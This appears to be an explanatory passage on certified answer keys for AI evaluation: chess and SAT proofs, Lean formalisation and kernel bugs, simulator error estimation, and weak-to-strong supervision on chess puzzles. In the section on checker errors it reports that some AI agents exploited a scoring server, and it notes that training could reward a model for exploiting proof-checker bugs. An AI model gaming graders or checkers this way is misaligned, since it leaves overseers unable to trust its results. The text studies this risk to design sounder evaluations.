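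Anyone who knows the rules of chess can check the proof of a forced checkmate. The proof is a tree that gives one move for the attacker at each turn, covers every legal reply, and ends every branch in checkmate. If the defender had 30 replies every time, a mate in three would have 900 branches and a mate in eight about 22 billion. Real trees are usually much smaller because a check leaves the defender few legal moves. Engines normally print only one branch, so an experimenter who wants the whole proof has to generate the others.

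A program can check a tablebase entry against the entries one move away, by the same rules used to build the table. For example, if the entry is a win in nine half-moves, some legal move must lead to a position the opponent loses in eight.

Without the move counts, wrong entries could support one another in a circle, with each "win" leading to a "loss" and none ever reaching checkmate. A count that falls with every move prevents this. The Syzygy tables restart the count after a capture or a pawn move, but players cannot undo those moves, so the argument still holds. Checking one entry assumes that its neighbors are right, and they depend on their own neighbors, so a full certificate for a difficult endgame could include a large part of the 18.4-terabyte database.

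Researchers have solved some games from the starting position. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that checkers is a draw with best play. The complete proof would have taken tens of terabytes, so they stored only its top part, about ten million positions. To follow a line beyond that part, a reader has to run the solver again until the line reaches a database of endgames with ten or fewer pieces. Someone who accepts the result therefore trusts the solver and the database as well as the stored proof.

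An engine's score of +0.7 pawns in a middlegame comes without a proof. A full record of the engine's search would not provide one, because every line of play in it ends in an estimate. It is also unclear what a proof would have to show, since +0.7 is not a win, a draw or a loss. Stockfish's scores are forecasts of its results when it plays itself, so experimenters can test them over thousands of games but cannot confirm the score of a single position.

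Lichess puzzles include both kinds of label. An experimenter can prove that a solution wins if it is a forced mate. If it only wins a knight, the experimenter usually has to trust the engine's evaluation that the extra knight is worth having and that no other move is as good.

### Why some answers have no short certificate

Complexity theory helps explain why certificates differ so much in size. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class *NP* if every yes answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Short" means the certificate's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is a short certificate. SAT is also *NP-complete*, so a program can turn the search for any such certificate into a SAT problem.

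A yes-or-no question is in the class *coNP* if every no answer has a short certificate, as every yes answer does in NP. Whether a formula is unsatisfiable is a coNP question, since one satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. Proving a yes answer requires ruling out every assignment. Most researchers believe that no proof format can do this briefly for every unsatisfiable formula, because such a format would make NP and coNP the same.

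In 1985 Armin Haken studied formulas encoding the false claim that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes without sharing. He proved that the shortest resolution refutations of these formulas grow exponentially with n. DRAT's extra rule allows short proofs for them, but not necessarily for all other formulas.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models disproved a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that any algorithm for SAT problems with at most three alternatives per clause must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The models found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. But as Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) explains, a running time can be less than exponential and still grow faster than any fixed power of the number of variables, so the result does not show that SAT has a fast algorithm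 or that unsatisfiable formulas have short proofs.

Some winning chess positions probably have no short proof that they are winning. Such a proof has to include a move, an answer to every possible reply, and so on until the game is won, and each round of replies multiplies the number of branches. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on boards of any size is *EXPTIME-complete*, which means that it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve in exponential time, and that no fast algorithm for it can exist. If every winning position on such boards had a short proof, so would every yes answer to any problem solvable in exponential time, which few researchers believe.

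These results describe how difficulty grows as boards or formulas get larger. Ordinary chess has a fixed board, so the theorem does not rule out a short proof for any particular position, though it makes it less surprising that nobody has one for a typical middlegame.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A certificate can be valid even if the formula it certifies misstates the original question. Someone has to translate the question into clauses before a SAT solver can run. If a program mistakenly added clauses to the Pythagorean triples formula, the formula could become unsatisfiable even though a coloring existed, and the solver's proof would still pass the check. *Formally Proving the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Conjecture* (Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp, 2017) addresses this risk by proving in Coq, a proof assistant, that the formula represents the original problem.

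Mathematical statements can also be formalized incorrectly. Xena gives two lines of Lean that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it. An error that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because a system could then prove it and appear to have solved the original problem.

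A Lean file can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed that it covered more. The Lean version of the result on the Exponential Time Hypothesis proves a slightly weaker bound on running time than the manuscript, though Popular AI notes that either bound would refute the hypothesis.

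In December 2026, OpenAI released papers on four-dimensional spaces that have the topology of a sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the accompanying Lean proof covers one such space, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but an experimenter who used the claim of infinitely many as a label would have no Lean proof of it.

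Comparator, a tool for Lean, reduces how much people have to read to know what a proof establishes. It takes one file that states the theorem and another that proves it. According to its documentation on Reservoir, a successful run guarantees that the statements in the two files match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The Reservoir package *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* applies the tool to the disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A reader needs to audit only the file that states the theorem, which uses definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

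Some formal statements are too long to check easily. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. Most of those lines come from an AI-written library. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the more exotic definitions carefully. It presents the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a mistake would probably have made the theorem false. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of research papers, warns that people still need to verify that its formal statements match the originals.

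### Errors in the checker

The checker can be wrong too. Under the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number N eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly replace it with N/2 when it is even and 3N + 1 when it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura, who created Lean, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check part of certain definitions, so it would accept a proof of a falsehood. He and his colleagues had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report.

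Users can guard against such bugs by running a second, independently written checker. But the false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main such checker for Lean, by exploiting a separate bug that the nanoda developers had already fixed in the current version. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the repaired kernel, adds that the exploit worked even under Comparator.

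How much a second checker helps is disputed. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. He compares storing full proofs for independent checking to towing a spare car that also breaks down. But two days later de Moura reported that an AI specialized in cybersecurity had helped to find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker can therefore stop errors that the first lets through, although these bugs came from a deliberate search and not from a proof that anyone was relying on.

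Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own correctness proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and the original Lean kernel checked it, so relying on con-leche still requires some trust in both. Compiler faults could also affect con-leche, so the developers made a second version in the programming language Rust. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

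Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. That is reassuring for ordinary use, but an experiment that rewards a student whenever a checker accepts its proof is riskier, because training would also reward exploiting any bug the student found. Some of Wen and colleagues' AI agents exploited the scoring server, and a proof checker would be a similar target. Using one checker for training and others to grade the final answers would be safer.

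### Test sets limited to what machines can certify

Accepting only certified labels also changes which questions are in the test. In chess, this rule keeps forced mates and small endgames but removes most middlegames. In SAT, it removes formulas that the solver cannot finish or whose proofs are too large to store. In mathematics, it favors subjects whose definitions are already in a library such as Mathlib. OpenAI's October results had already been filtered once before anyone looked for certificates. According to Leech and colleagues, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems to get 372 results.

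A student's performance on questions with certified answers may not predict its performance on other questions. As with Lichess puzzles, a student could do well on forced mates but poorly on quiet positions. Requiring the student to supply its own certificates creates a different bias, because a student that can give the right answer but cannot write a formal proof gets no credit.

Researchers could use small endgames to estimate the first bias, because tablebases also cover positions where a win takes hundreds of moves. They could compare the student's accuracy on positions with a short forced mate with its accuracy on the other positions. The short mates would have compact certificates even without the tablebase. A large gap would suggest that scores from certified middlegame positions may not apply to middlegames in general.

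## Numerical simulators as sources of scientific labels

Many scientific questions are about what a physical system will do, such as how much pressure air loses on its way into a jet engine. A numerical simulator can often give the answer to within a tenth of a percent, which no expert could do by looking at a drawing of the inlet.

A simulator starts from equations that describe how the system behaves. It divides space into a grid and time into short steps, then applies an approximate version of the equations at every grid point. For heat spreading along a metal rod, one simple version is:

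new temperature = old temperature + k × (left neighbor − 2 × old temperature + right neighbor)

The constant k depends on the metal, the grid spacing and the time step. Suppose k is 0.25 and the whole rod is at 0 degrees except for one grid point at 100. After one step, that point is at 50 and its two neighbors are at 25. The program repeats this until it reaches the time given in the question.

The experimenter can use the simulator's numerical result as the label, with some tolerance, or compare two results, for example to label which of two inlets loses less pressure. A comparison is only reliable if the difference between the two results is larger than the simulator's error, much as a best-move label in chess is only reliable if the second-best move is clearly worse.

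### Verification and validation

In *Verification*, an encyclopedia entry on numerical accuracy, Roy distinguishes verification, which means checking how close a simulation's result is to the exact solution of the equations, from validation, which means checking how well the equations match experiments. A simulation of the rod could fail verification because the grid is too coarse, or fail validation because the equation ignores heat that escapes into the air.

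Engineers can verify the program itself by choosing an answer and adding a term to the equations that makes this answer exactly right. They then run the program on finer and finer grids and check that the error shrinks at the expected rate. Researchers found bugs in Z3 and CVC4 in a similar way, by building formulas whose answers they already knew.

Engineers can also check a single run by substituting the result back into the grid equations. Like checking a certificate, this takes much less work than finding the solution. But it only shows that the program has solved the grid version of the equations, and the size of the mismatch doesn't directly give the size of the error. In one of Roy's examples, a fluid flowing through a bed of packed spheres, the mismatch had to fall to about a millionth of its initial size before the pressure gradient was accurate to 0.01 percent. The check also doesn't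 detect the *discretization error*, which is the difference between the grid version and the exact equations and is often larger than the other numerical errors.

### Estimating the error without knowing the answer

Engineers can estimate the discretization error by running the same simulation on two grids. Suppose a method is *second-order*, meaning that halving the grid spacing cuts the error to about a quarter. It gives 1.040 on a coarse grid and 1.010 on one twice as fine. If the error on the fine grid is e, the error on the coarse grid is 4e, so the difference of 0.030 is 3e. The fine-grid error is therefore 0.010, and the estimate of the exact answer is 1.000. This is *Richardson extrapolation*, and its general form is:

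estimate = fine result + (fine result − coarse result) / (rᵖ − 1)

Here r is the ratio of the grid spacings and p is the order of the method.

The estimate depends heavily on p. If the method is first-order on this problem, halving the spacing only halves the error, and the same two results give an estimate of 0.980. A third grid, with the spacing halved again, can distinguish the two cases, because a second-order method should give about 1.0025 and a first-order method about 0.995.

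NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial from a US government partnership on flow simulation, works through a real case in which an inlet's pressure recovery was computed on three grids. Pressure recovery is the share of the air's total pressure that remains after the air passes through the inlet. The results were 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050, from the coarsest grid to the finest. They imply an order of convergence of 1.79, a little below the theoretical 2, and an extrapolated value of 0.97130.

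The tutorial reports an uncertainty of 0.103 percent, which includes a safety factor of 1.25. For studies with only two grids, it recommends a factor of 3. In the example above, this factor would give a range of 0.980 to 1.040 around the fine-grid result, just wide enough to include the first-order estimate. An experimenter could accept any answer in this range, or ask for comparisons only between designs whose ranges do not overlap.

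### When extrapolation fails

Richardson extrapolation works only if the grids are fine enough for the error to shrink at a steady rate. On coarser grids, two results can agree and both be wrong. *Predictions of flow distortions inside a serpentine diffuser from large-eddy simulations* (2025) compares simulated pressures in a curved duct with an experiment. With one set of models, the error hardly changed between the coarser grids, because the simulation was approaching the result for a fluid without viscosity. The error began to fall only on finer grids. Someone who ran only the coarse grids might have concluded that the result had converged.

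The method also assumes that the solution is smooth, so it is invalid near a shock wave, though the NPARC Alliance considers it usable for quantities computed from the whole flow.

In turbulent flow, the quantity of interest is usually an average over time, and a simulation of limited length gives that average with some random error. Suppose the third grid in the example should give 1.0025 but random error raises the result to 1.0125. The results now fall from 1.040 to 1.010 and then rise, and no value of p fits them. *Estimating Uncertainties in Statistics Computed from DNS* (Oliver, Malaya and colleagues, 2013) presents a statistical version of the method that estimates discretization error and random error together, and applies it to turbulent flow between two walls. For the average velocity and several other quantities, the discretization error was generally well below 1 percent, but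 it was often as large as the random error. Specialists had assumed that the random error was larger. For some other quantities, a finer simulation contradicted the method's predictions, so the paper gives no estimate.

Simulations of some fluid flows do not converge as the grid gets finer. When two layers of fluid slide past each other, for example, small disturbances at the boundary roll up into vortices. *Construction of approximate entropy measure valued solutions for hyperbolic systems* (2014) simulates this on a series of finer grids and finds no sign of convergence, because each finer grid produces smaller structures. *Statistical solutions of hyperbolic systems of conservation laws* (2019) repeats the simulation with many random disturbances and finds that the mean and variance converge, although individual runs still do not. An experimenter could therefore use the average density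 at a point as a label, but not the density from a single run, which changes with the grid.

### Right about the equations, wrong about the world

A simulation can pass every numerical check and still disagree with experiment. *Lyapunov exponent and Wasserstein metric as validation tools for assessing short-time dynamics* (2018) simulates air flowing past a flameholder, a blunt object that keeps a flame in place. Three grids gave nearly the same velocities downstream, but they differed from the measured velocities. One possible reason, which a finer grid would not correct, is that the simulation assumed smooth airflow at the inlet when the airflow in the experiment may not have been smooth.

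Whether a simulator's label is correct depends on the question. A question about what a given set of equations predicts from a given starting state belongs to a *closed-rule domain*, where a complete set of written rules fixes the right answer to every question. The simulator's label for it is correct to within numerical error. If the question is about what real air would do, the label could be wrong.

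Laboratory measurements settle some of these cases. An experimenter could measure a sample of the systems in the test and see how often the simulator is right. But measurements have errors too, and a disagreement between measurement and simulator does not show whether the equations or the assumed inlet conditions are wrong. Simulators are also most useful where measurement is expensive or impossible, so the sample may not represent the hardest questions.

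### Networks that beat the solver that trained them

A simulation's *fidelity* is how closely it approximates the exact solution of its equations, or a more accurate theory. A low-fidelity simulation can serve as the supervisor and a high-fidelity one as the oracle. Koehler and Thuerey (2025) found in *Neural Emulator Superiority* that a neural network trained only on a low-fidelity solver's output can be more accurate than the solver, contrary to the usual expectation.

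They compared each network with its training solver using what they call the superiority ratio:

superiority ratio = network's error / training solver's error

Both errors are relative to a high-fidelity reference, so a ratio below 1 means that the network has beaten its supervisor.

They first proved that this can happen for three linear equations, in which u is the simulated quantity, x is position and t is time:

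- Advection, ∂u/∂t + c ∂u/∂x = 0, moves a pattern along at speed c.
- Diffusion, ∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂x², smooths a pattern out at a rate set by ν.
- The Poisson equation, −∂²u/∂x² = f, gives the steady state that a source f produces.

The students in these proofs were simple formulas with one or two adjustable numbers. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026), the doctoral thesis of the same first author, plots a diffusion case. Diffusion shrinks waves, and the training solver shrinks them too little. With the thesis's settings, the student is trained on a wave about 6.7 grid points long. After one step, the exact solution keeps 80.1 percent of this wave's height, while the solver keeps 82.9 percent and the student matches the solver exactly. On a shorter wave that the student was not trained on, four grid points long, the exact solution keeps 54.0 percent,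 the solver 66.7 and the student 58.5, so the student's error is almost two-thirds smaller than the solver's.

The improvement comes from the form of the student's formula, which matches a different numerical method. That method shrinks short waves too much, which offsets part of the solver's error. When Koehler and Thuerey gave a student the same form as its solver, it relearned the solver. More varied training data also weakened the effect. In an advection test on a wave that fits into the domain five times, the ratio was 0.57 for a student trained on only the longest wave, 1.00 for one trained on the seven longest, and 2.30 for one trained on the twenty longest.

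The researchers then trained small neural networks, with 27,000 to 33,000 parameters each, on Burgers' equation:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

Here the speed of a wave depends on its height, so smooth waves steepen into shocks. An accurate solver has to refine its guess several times at each step. The training solver stopped after one round, which made it move shocks incorrectly, while the reference solver continued until the result had converged. The networks learned to predict one step ahead from early, smooth states. In the test, each network ran for many steps by taking its own output as the next input. These are the median ratios over 30 training runs:

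| Network | How it combines grid points | Lowest ratio in 10 steps | Ratio at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated ResNet | Nearby points and some farther away | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| ConvNet | Nearby points only | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| UNet | Several resolutions at once | 0.86 | 1.11 |
| Fourier neural operator | Waves across the whole domain | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| Transformer | Every point with every other | 1.00 | 1.68 |

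All five networks started with a ratio of 1.00 because they were trained to copy the solver's individual steps. Four of them then became more accurate than the solver because their errors accumulated more slowly. Koehler and Thuerey attribute this to the networks learning a smoother version of the solver's rule, without some of its systematic errors. Limiting what a network can represent seems to help. In a separate advection test, a Fourier neural operator restricted to two wave components reached a ratio of 0.59 after ten steps, compared with 0.88 when it had twelve. With only one component, it could not learn the problem, and its ratio was 6.35.

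The effect also occurs only when the supervisor is poor. When the training solver for Burgers' equation used two rounds of refinement, the UNet's best ratio was only 0.97, and with three or four rounds it never beat the solver. Even in the original setup, the UNet and the Fourier neural operator had lost their advantage by step 10. According to Köhler's thesis, errors accumulated more slowly in every architecture tested, but the transformer is a clear exception on Burgers' equation. All the experiments used one-dimensional equations on grids of 60 or 100 points, so it is unclear how often the effect occurs in practical simulations. Koehler and Thuerey also cite a 2024 study by Mohan and colleagues in which networks learned the errors in their simulation data.

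### How this compares with weak-to-strong generalization

The setup resembles the weak-to-strong experiments with language models. In both cases, the student does better than its supervisor if it doesn't copy the supervisor's errors. The ratio also gives a rough performance gap recovered (PGR). The dilated ResNet removed 35 percent of its solver's error, so its PGR would be 0.35 if a network trained on correct labels made no errors, and higher if that network made some.

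But the students improve for different reasons. A pretrained language model may already have learned the task, whereas Koehler and Thuerey's networks started from random parameters. Those that outperformed their supervisors had a structure that suited the problem. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same local rule everywhere, as the equation does. The transformer, which has no such structure, did worse than its supervisor.

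Burns and colleagues' students also outperformed their supervisors on the same kind of question they had trained on, whereas the Burgers networks were no better than their solver at the single steps they had trained on and beat it only over many steps. The simulator results are therefore good evidence that a student can overcome systematic errors in its labels, but they provide little evidence about whether weak labels can draw out what a large pretrained model knows.

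If the answer key comes from the solver that generated a network's training data, the network would be marked wrong where it is more accurate than that solver. Answer keys written by experts have the same problem. Köhler notes that most fixed, published benchmarks do not let users choose a separate reference solver.

### The fidelity ladder in chemistry

In chemistry, higher fidelity usually means a more accurate theory rather than a finer grid. Chemists calculate a molecule's energy from the Schrödinger equation, which they can solve exactly only for very small systems. *Density functional theory* (DFT) is an approximation that uses the overall density of the electrons and takes relatively little computation. *Coupled-cluster theory* accounts for the interactions between electrons in more detail and takes far more computation. *Machine-learning interatomic potentials achieving CCSD(T) accuracy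 for systems with extended covalent networks* (Ikeda, Forslund and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, CCSD(T), as a route to "chemical accuracy", meaning errors of about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of that size changes a predicted equilibrium constant by a factor of about five.

Neural networks can learn from both levels. *Approaching coupled cluster accuracy with a general-purpose neural network potential* introduces ANI-1ccx, which predicts a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. The researchers trained it on DFT data and then retrained it on coupled-cluster data. It approaches coupled-cluster accuracy on several benchmarks and runs billions of times faster than coupled-cluster calculations. *The interlocking process in molecular machines explained by a combined approach* reports that the DFT dataset contained five million molecular arrangements,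 and the coupled-cluster dataset about 500,000 selected from them. Two of the network's hidden layers stayed fixed during retraining, which kept it from overfitting the smaller dataset.

Even fewer accurate labels can be enough for a single substance. *Machine learning potentials from transfer learning of periodic correlated electronic structure methods* (2022) trains networks for liquid water on 531 arrangements computed with a less computationally demanding method, then on about 200 energies from a more accurate one. This worked better than training on the 200 energies alone or training a network to correct the first method's results.

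In these studies the student eventually sees the oracle's labels, so they are not weak-to-strong experiments. But the ANI data would suit one. Since the coupled-cluster calculations reuse arrangements from the DFT set, about 500,000 items have both a weak and a strong label. An experimenter could train a student on the DFT labels alone and keep the coupled-cluster labels for scoring. The test would cover a narrow part of chemistry, because the molecules contain only hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen and have at most eight non-hydrogen atoms, according to *Artificial intelligence-enhanced quantum chemical method with broad applicability*.

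Labels computed with density functional theory (DFT) have known biases. A widely used version called PBE puts the band gap of silicon, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, at about 0.6 electronvolts. Experiments show that it is about 1.1. Without a measurement to compare against, a network can match its labels closely without anyone knowing how well the labels match reality. *Fine-Tuning Unifies Foundational Machine-learned Interatomic Potential Architectures at ab initio Accuracy* (2025) finds that general-purpose networks miss the small energy barrier a proton crosses in certain short hydrogen bonds. Further training on DFT data for the specific system restored the barrier, but the data came from simulations that treat nuclei as classical particles, and protons are light enough for quantum effects to matter.

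Coupled-cluster theory is also an imperfect source of labels. It can fail for molecules whose bonds are breaking, and Ikeda and colleagues note that its availability is limited for the repeating structures of solids.

### Weather models and reanalysis data

Machine-learning weather models are trained on labels that combine simulation with measurement. To make a *reanalysis*, a forecasting center runs one version of its simulator over past decades and keeps correcting it with observations from weather stations, balloons and satellites. The result is a complete record of the atmosphere, including places where nobody took measurements. The best-known reanalysis, ERA5 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), has hourly data on a grid with points about 31 kilometers apart.

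Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of ERA5 reanalysis data and reported in 2023 that it was more accurate than ECMWF's main conventional forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 test targets. GraphCast therefore beat a close relative of the simulator that helped produce its labels. But this is not weak-to-strong generalization, because the labels were better than the forecasts GraphCast beat. A reanalysis uses observations from the time it describes, which aren't available to a forecast.

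The comparison also relied on simulators for its reference answers. Google DeepMind scored GraphCast against ERA5 and the conventional forecast against ECMWF's operational record of the weather. This avoided penalizing either system for differences between the two records, but neither record is a direct measurement.

ERA5 has known errors. It was too cold in the lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006, and ECMWF later released a corrected version for those years, which fall within GraphCast's training period. It also underestimates the winds in the strongest tropical cyclones, partly because its grid is too coarse to capture a storm's core. A model that learned to make storms too weak could still score well against ERA5. Direct wind measurements would reveal the problem only where there were instruments.

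### Language models and simulated physics

Few published tests check language models' predictions against simulator results, and those from 2025 and 2026 mostly cover physics that people can work out themselves. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) uses a simulator to generate questions and answers about pulleys, collisions, springs and rotation, for both training and testing language models. Models that did better on the simulated questions also tended to do better on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad (rank correlation 0.79). This suggests that the simulated questions measure something useful, but people wrote and solved the Olympiad problems, so the correlation is not evidence about questions beyond human ability.

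Two other benchmarks use video. *IntPhys 2* (2025) tests whether models can tell if objects in simulated scenes behave as they would on Earth, which people can usually judge by watching. *Apple-π* (2026) takes positions, speeds and collisions directly from a simulator. When a formula gives the exact answer, as it does for an ideal collision, the benchmark uses the formula as its answer key and the simulator's result only for diagnosis.

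None of these three benchmarks combines weak supervision with questions that only a simulator can answer. An experimenter could combine them by training a language model to predict which of two inlets loses less pressure, using answers from a coarse-grid simulation, and then scoring it on new designs against answers from a fine-grid simulation. The coarse simulation, acting as the weak supervisor, would make systematic errors, as humans often do, and the experimenter could vary the size of those errors by changing the grid.

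## Weak supervisors and strong students on chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in chess, using models from the GPT-4 family. The models have the same design and pretraining data, but the largest took millions of times more computation to train than the smallest.

The researchers drew their puzzles at random from the Lichess collection. They trained each supervisor on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers. The supervisor then labeled another 50,000 with the move it gave the highest probability, and the student trained on those labels. The researchers used a further 5,000 puzzles for testing.

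The models received each puzzle as a text list of the game's moves up to the puzzle position and had to write the next move. In one of the easier puzzles, rated 695, Black gives up the queen for a rook so that a rook can deliver checkmate a move later. Lichess asks its users for the whole solution, but only the first move counted here, so a model could score by capturing the rook without having seen the checkmate.

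The pretraining data for all of the models included chess games between players rated 1800 or higher, with the players' bad moves as well as their good ones.

### Larger students recovered less of the gap

With the smallest supervisors, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was close to zero. When the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student, PGR could exceed 40 percent. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas it rose on language tasks.

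Part of this fall comes from the calculation, because a larger student has a higher ceiling. But the students' accuracy also leveled off, and Burns and colleagues thought it might even decline for the largest students. Those students agreed with their supervisor less often than smaller ones did, so they were not simply better at copying it.

The results look even worse when the students are compared with the same models before fine-tuning. The larger models could already solve some puzzles, and in some cases training on a much weaker supervisor's labels lowered their accuracy. PGR doesn't show this decline because it leaves out the student's starting accuracy. If a supervisor solves 20 percent of the puzzles, and training on its labels lowers the student's accuracy from 35 percent to 26, the student's PGR is positive even though it has lost 9 percentage points.

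### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Since small gaps gave better results than large ones, the researchers tried crossing a large gap in several small steps, a method known as *bootstrapping*:

1. The smallest model labels a set of puzzles, and a slightly larger model trains on those labels.
2. The larger model labels a new set of puzzles for the next model.
3. This continues until the largest model has trained on labels from the one before it.

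Suppose four models of increasing size would reach 20, 30, 45 and 60 percent accuracy if they trained on correct labels. If the first model supervises the last directly and a tenth of the gap is recovered, the last model reaches 24 percent. If each model instead supervises the next, and each step recovers 40 percent of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and what the next model would reach with correct labels, the second model reaches 24 percent, the third 32 and the fourth 43.

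For bootstrapping, Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models, with 50,000 new puzzles for each step. This raised PGR, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept rising with model size. The students still did worse than those trained on correct labels. Bootstrapping requires a series of models of suitable sizes, and it helped little or not at all on the other tasks they tried.

### Choosing which labels to trust

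Bootstrapping uses all of a supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tried to remove the wrong ones before training the student. Their method uses the supervisor's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that its last layer computes as it writes a piece of text:

1. Have the supervisor answer puzzles whose solutions are known, and mark each answer right or wrong.
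2. Save the hidden state from the end of each answer.
3. Train a small network, the *trust function*, to predict from the hidden state whether the answer is right.
4. Have the supervisor label new puzzles, and keep only the labels with the highest trust scores.
5. Train the student on those.

A model's internal state can contain evidence that its answer is wrong, even when the answer itself doesn't show it. In a test on chess, the trust function scored a correct label higher than a wrong one 96 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent when the function had only the hidden state from the end of the question, before the supervisor had written a move. So most of what it detected seems to concern the particular move, not just the difficulty of the puzzle.

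The researchers tested this on two families of language models, Qwen3 and OLMo2, with the smallest model in each as the supervisor. The Qwen3 supervisor solved 6.9 percent of the test puzzles and the OLMo2 supervisor 28.5 percent. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that each student solved, depending on its training labels:

| Student | Random weak labels | Weak labels with highest supervisor confidence | Weak labels with highest trust scores | Dataset labels |
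|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 23.0 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| OLMo2-1B | 34.7 | 37.1 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
| OLMo2-7B | 37.0 | 39.9 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| OLMo2-13B | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The largest Qwen3 student did better with trusted weak labels than with the dataset's own answers. The trusted labels were significantly better than the dataset's in four of the eight cases, significantly worse in three, and not significantly different in one.

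The OLMo2 results are much weaker, even though the supervisor was better. With trusted labels, the 13-billion-parameter student solved 41.5 percent of the puzzles, 13 points less than with dataset labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report this as a recovery of 76 percent, measured from the untrained student, which scored zero in their setup. Under the usual definition, which starts from the supervisor's 28.5 percent, PGR is 0.50. With random weak labels, PGR is 0.38, compared with 0.67 for the smallest OLMo2 student, so here too the larger students recovered less of the gap.

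The Qwen3 results with random labels are surprisingly good. The student solved 38.1 percent of puzzles, nearly as many as with dataset labels, even though its supervisor solved only 6.9 percent. The student may mainly have had to learn how to give its answer. The untrained models all scored zero, which suggests a problem with the answer format as much as with the chess.

The supervisor's labels may also have been more accurate than its test score suggests. If 6.9 percent of them had been right, giving every label a 6.9 percent chance of being right would have produced a Brier score (mean squared error) of 0.064. The trust function scored worse, at 0.11, although it was good at telling right labels from wrong ones and its probabilities were close to the true rates on average. This makes sense if a much larger share of the labels used to evaluate it were right.

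### Why trusted labels beat the dataset's

About 95 percent of the trusted labels matched the dataset's answers. Labels with some errors should not be better than labels without them, so the researchers looked for other differences.

The trusted labels came from easier puzzles on average, which may be better for training. To test this, the researchers drew random weak labels from puzzles with the same spread of difficulty ratings. This helped the smaller students. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 22.1 to 24.8 percent, close to the 25.4 percent it reached with trusted labels. But the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 38.1 to 35.9 percent, so easier puzzles do not explain its gains from trusted labels.

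Another test used the puzzles the trust function had selected but replaced the supervisor's moves with the dataset's answers. The largest student then solved 43.6 percent, compared with 44.1 percent with the supervisor's moves, so most of the advantage over ordinary dataset labels came from the choice of puzzles. Stockfish rated some of the supervisor's "wrong" moves above the dataset's answers, which may account for the 0.5-point difference.

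The 39.9 percent scored by the student with dataset labels was too low a ceiling for the headline result. That student trained on the same number of puzzles, but they were selected at random, and it did better with dataset labels on well-chosen puzzles. Against a ceiling of 43.6 percent, the trusted labels were about as good as correct ones but not meaningfully better, which is still a strong result.

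Uzunoğlu and colleagues also combined the trust function with a chain of models like the one used for bootstrapping. In these experiments, the chain helped little unless the trust function filtered out bad labels. For the 14-billion-parameter student, the chain without filtering raised accuracy from 38.1 to 39.1 percent. Filtering without the chain gave 44.1 percent, and the two together gave 48.2 percent. A single filtered step from the 8-billion-parameter model gave 46.1 percent.

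### The method needs correct labels to start

The trust function learns from puzzles with known answers. In the chess experiments, these puzzles came from the same collection as the ones it was later used to judge. Someone supervising a superhuman system would have no such answers for the questions that matter, and if they did, they could train the student on them directly.

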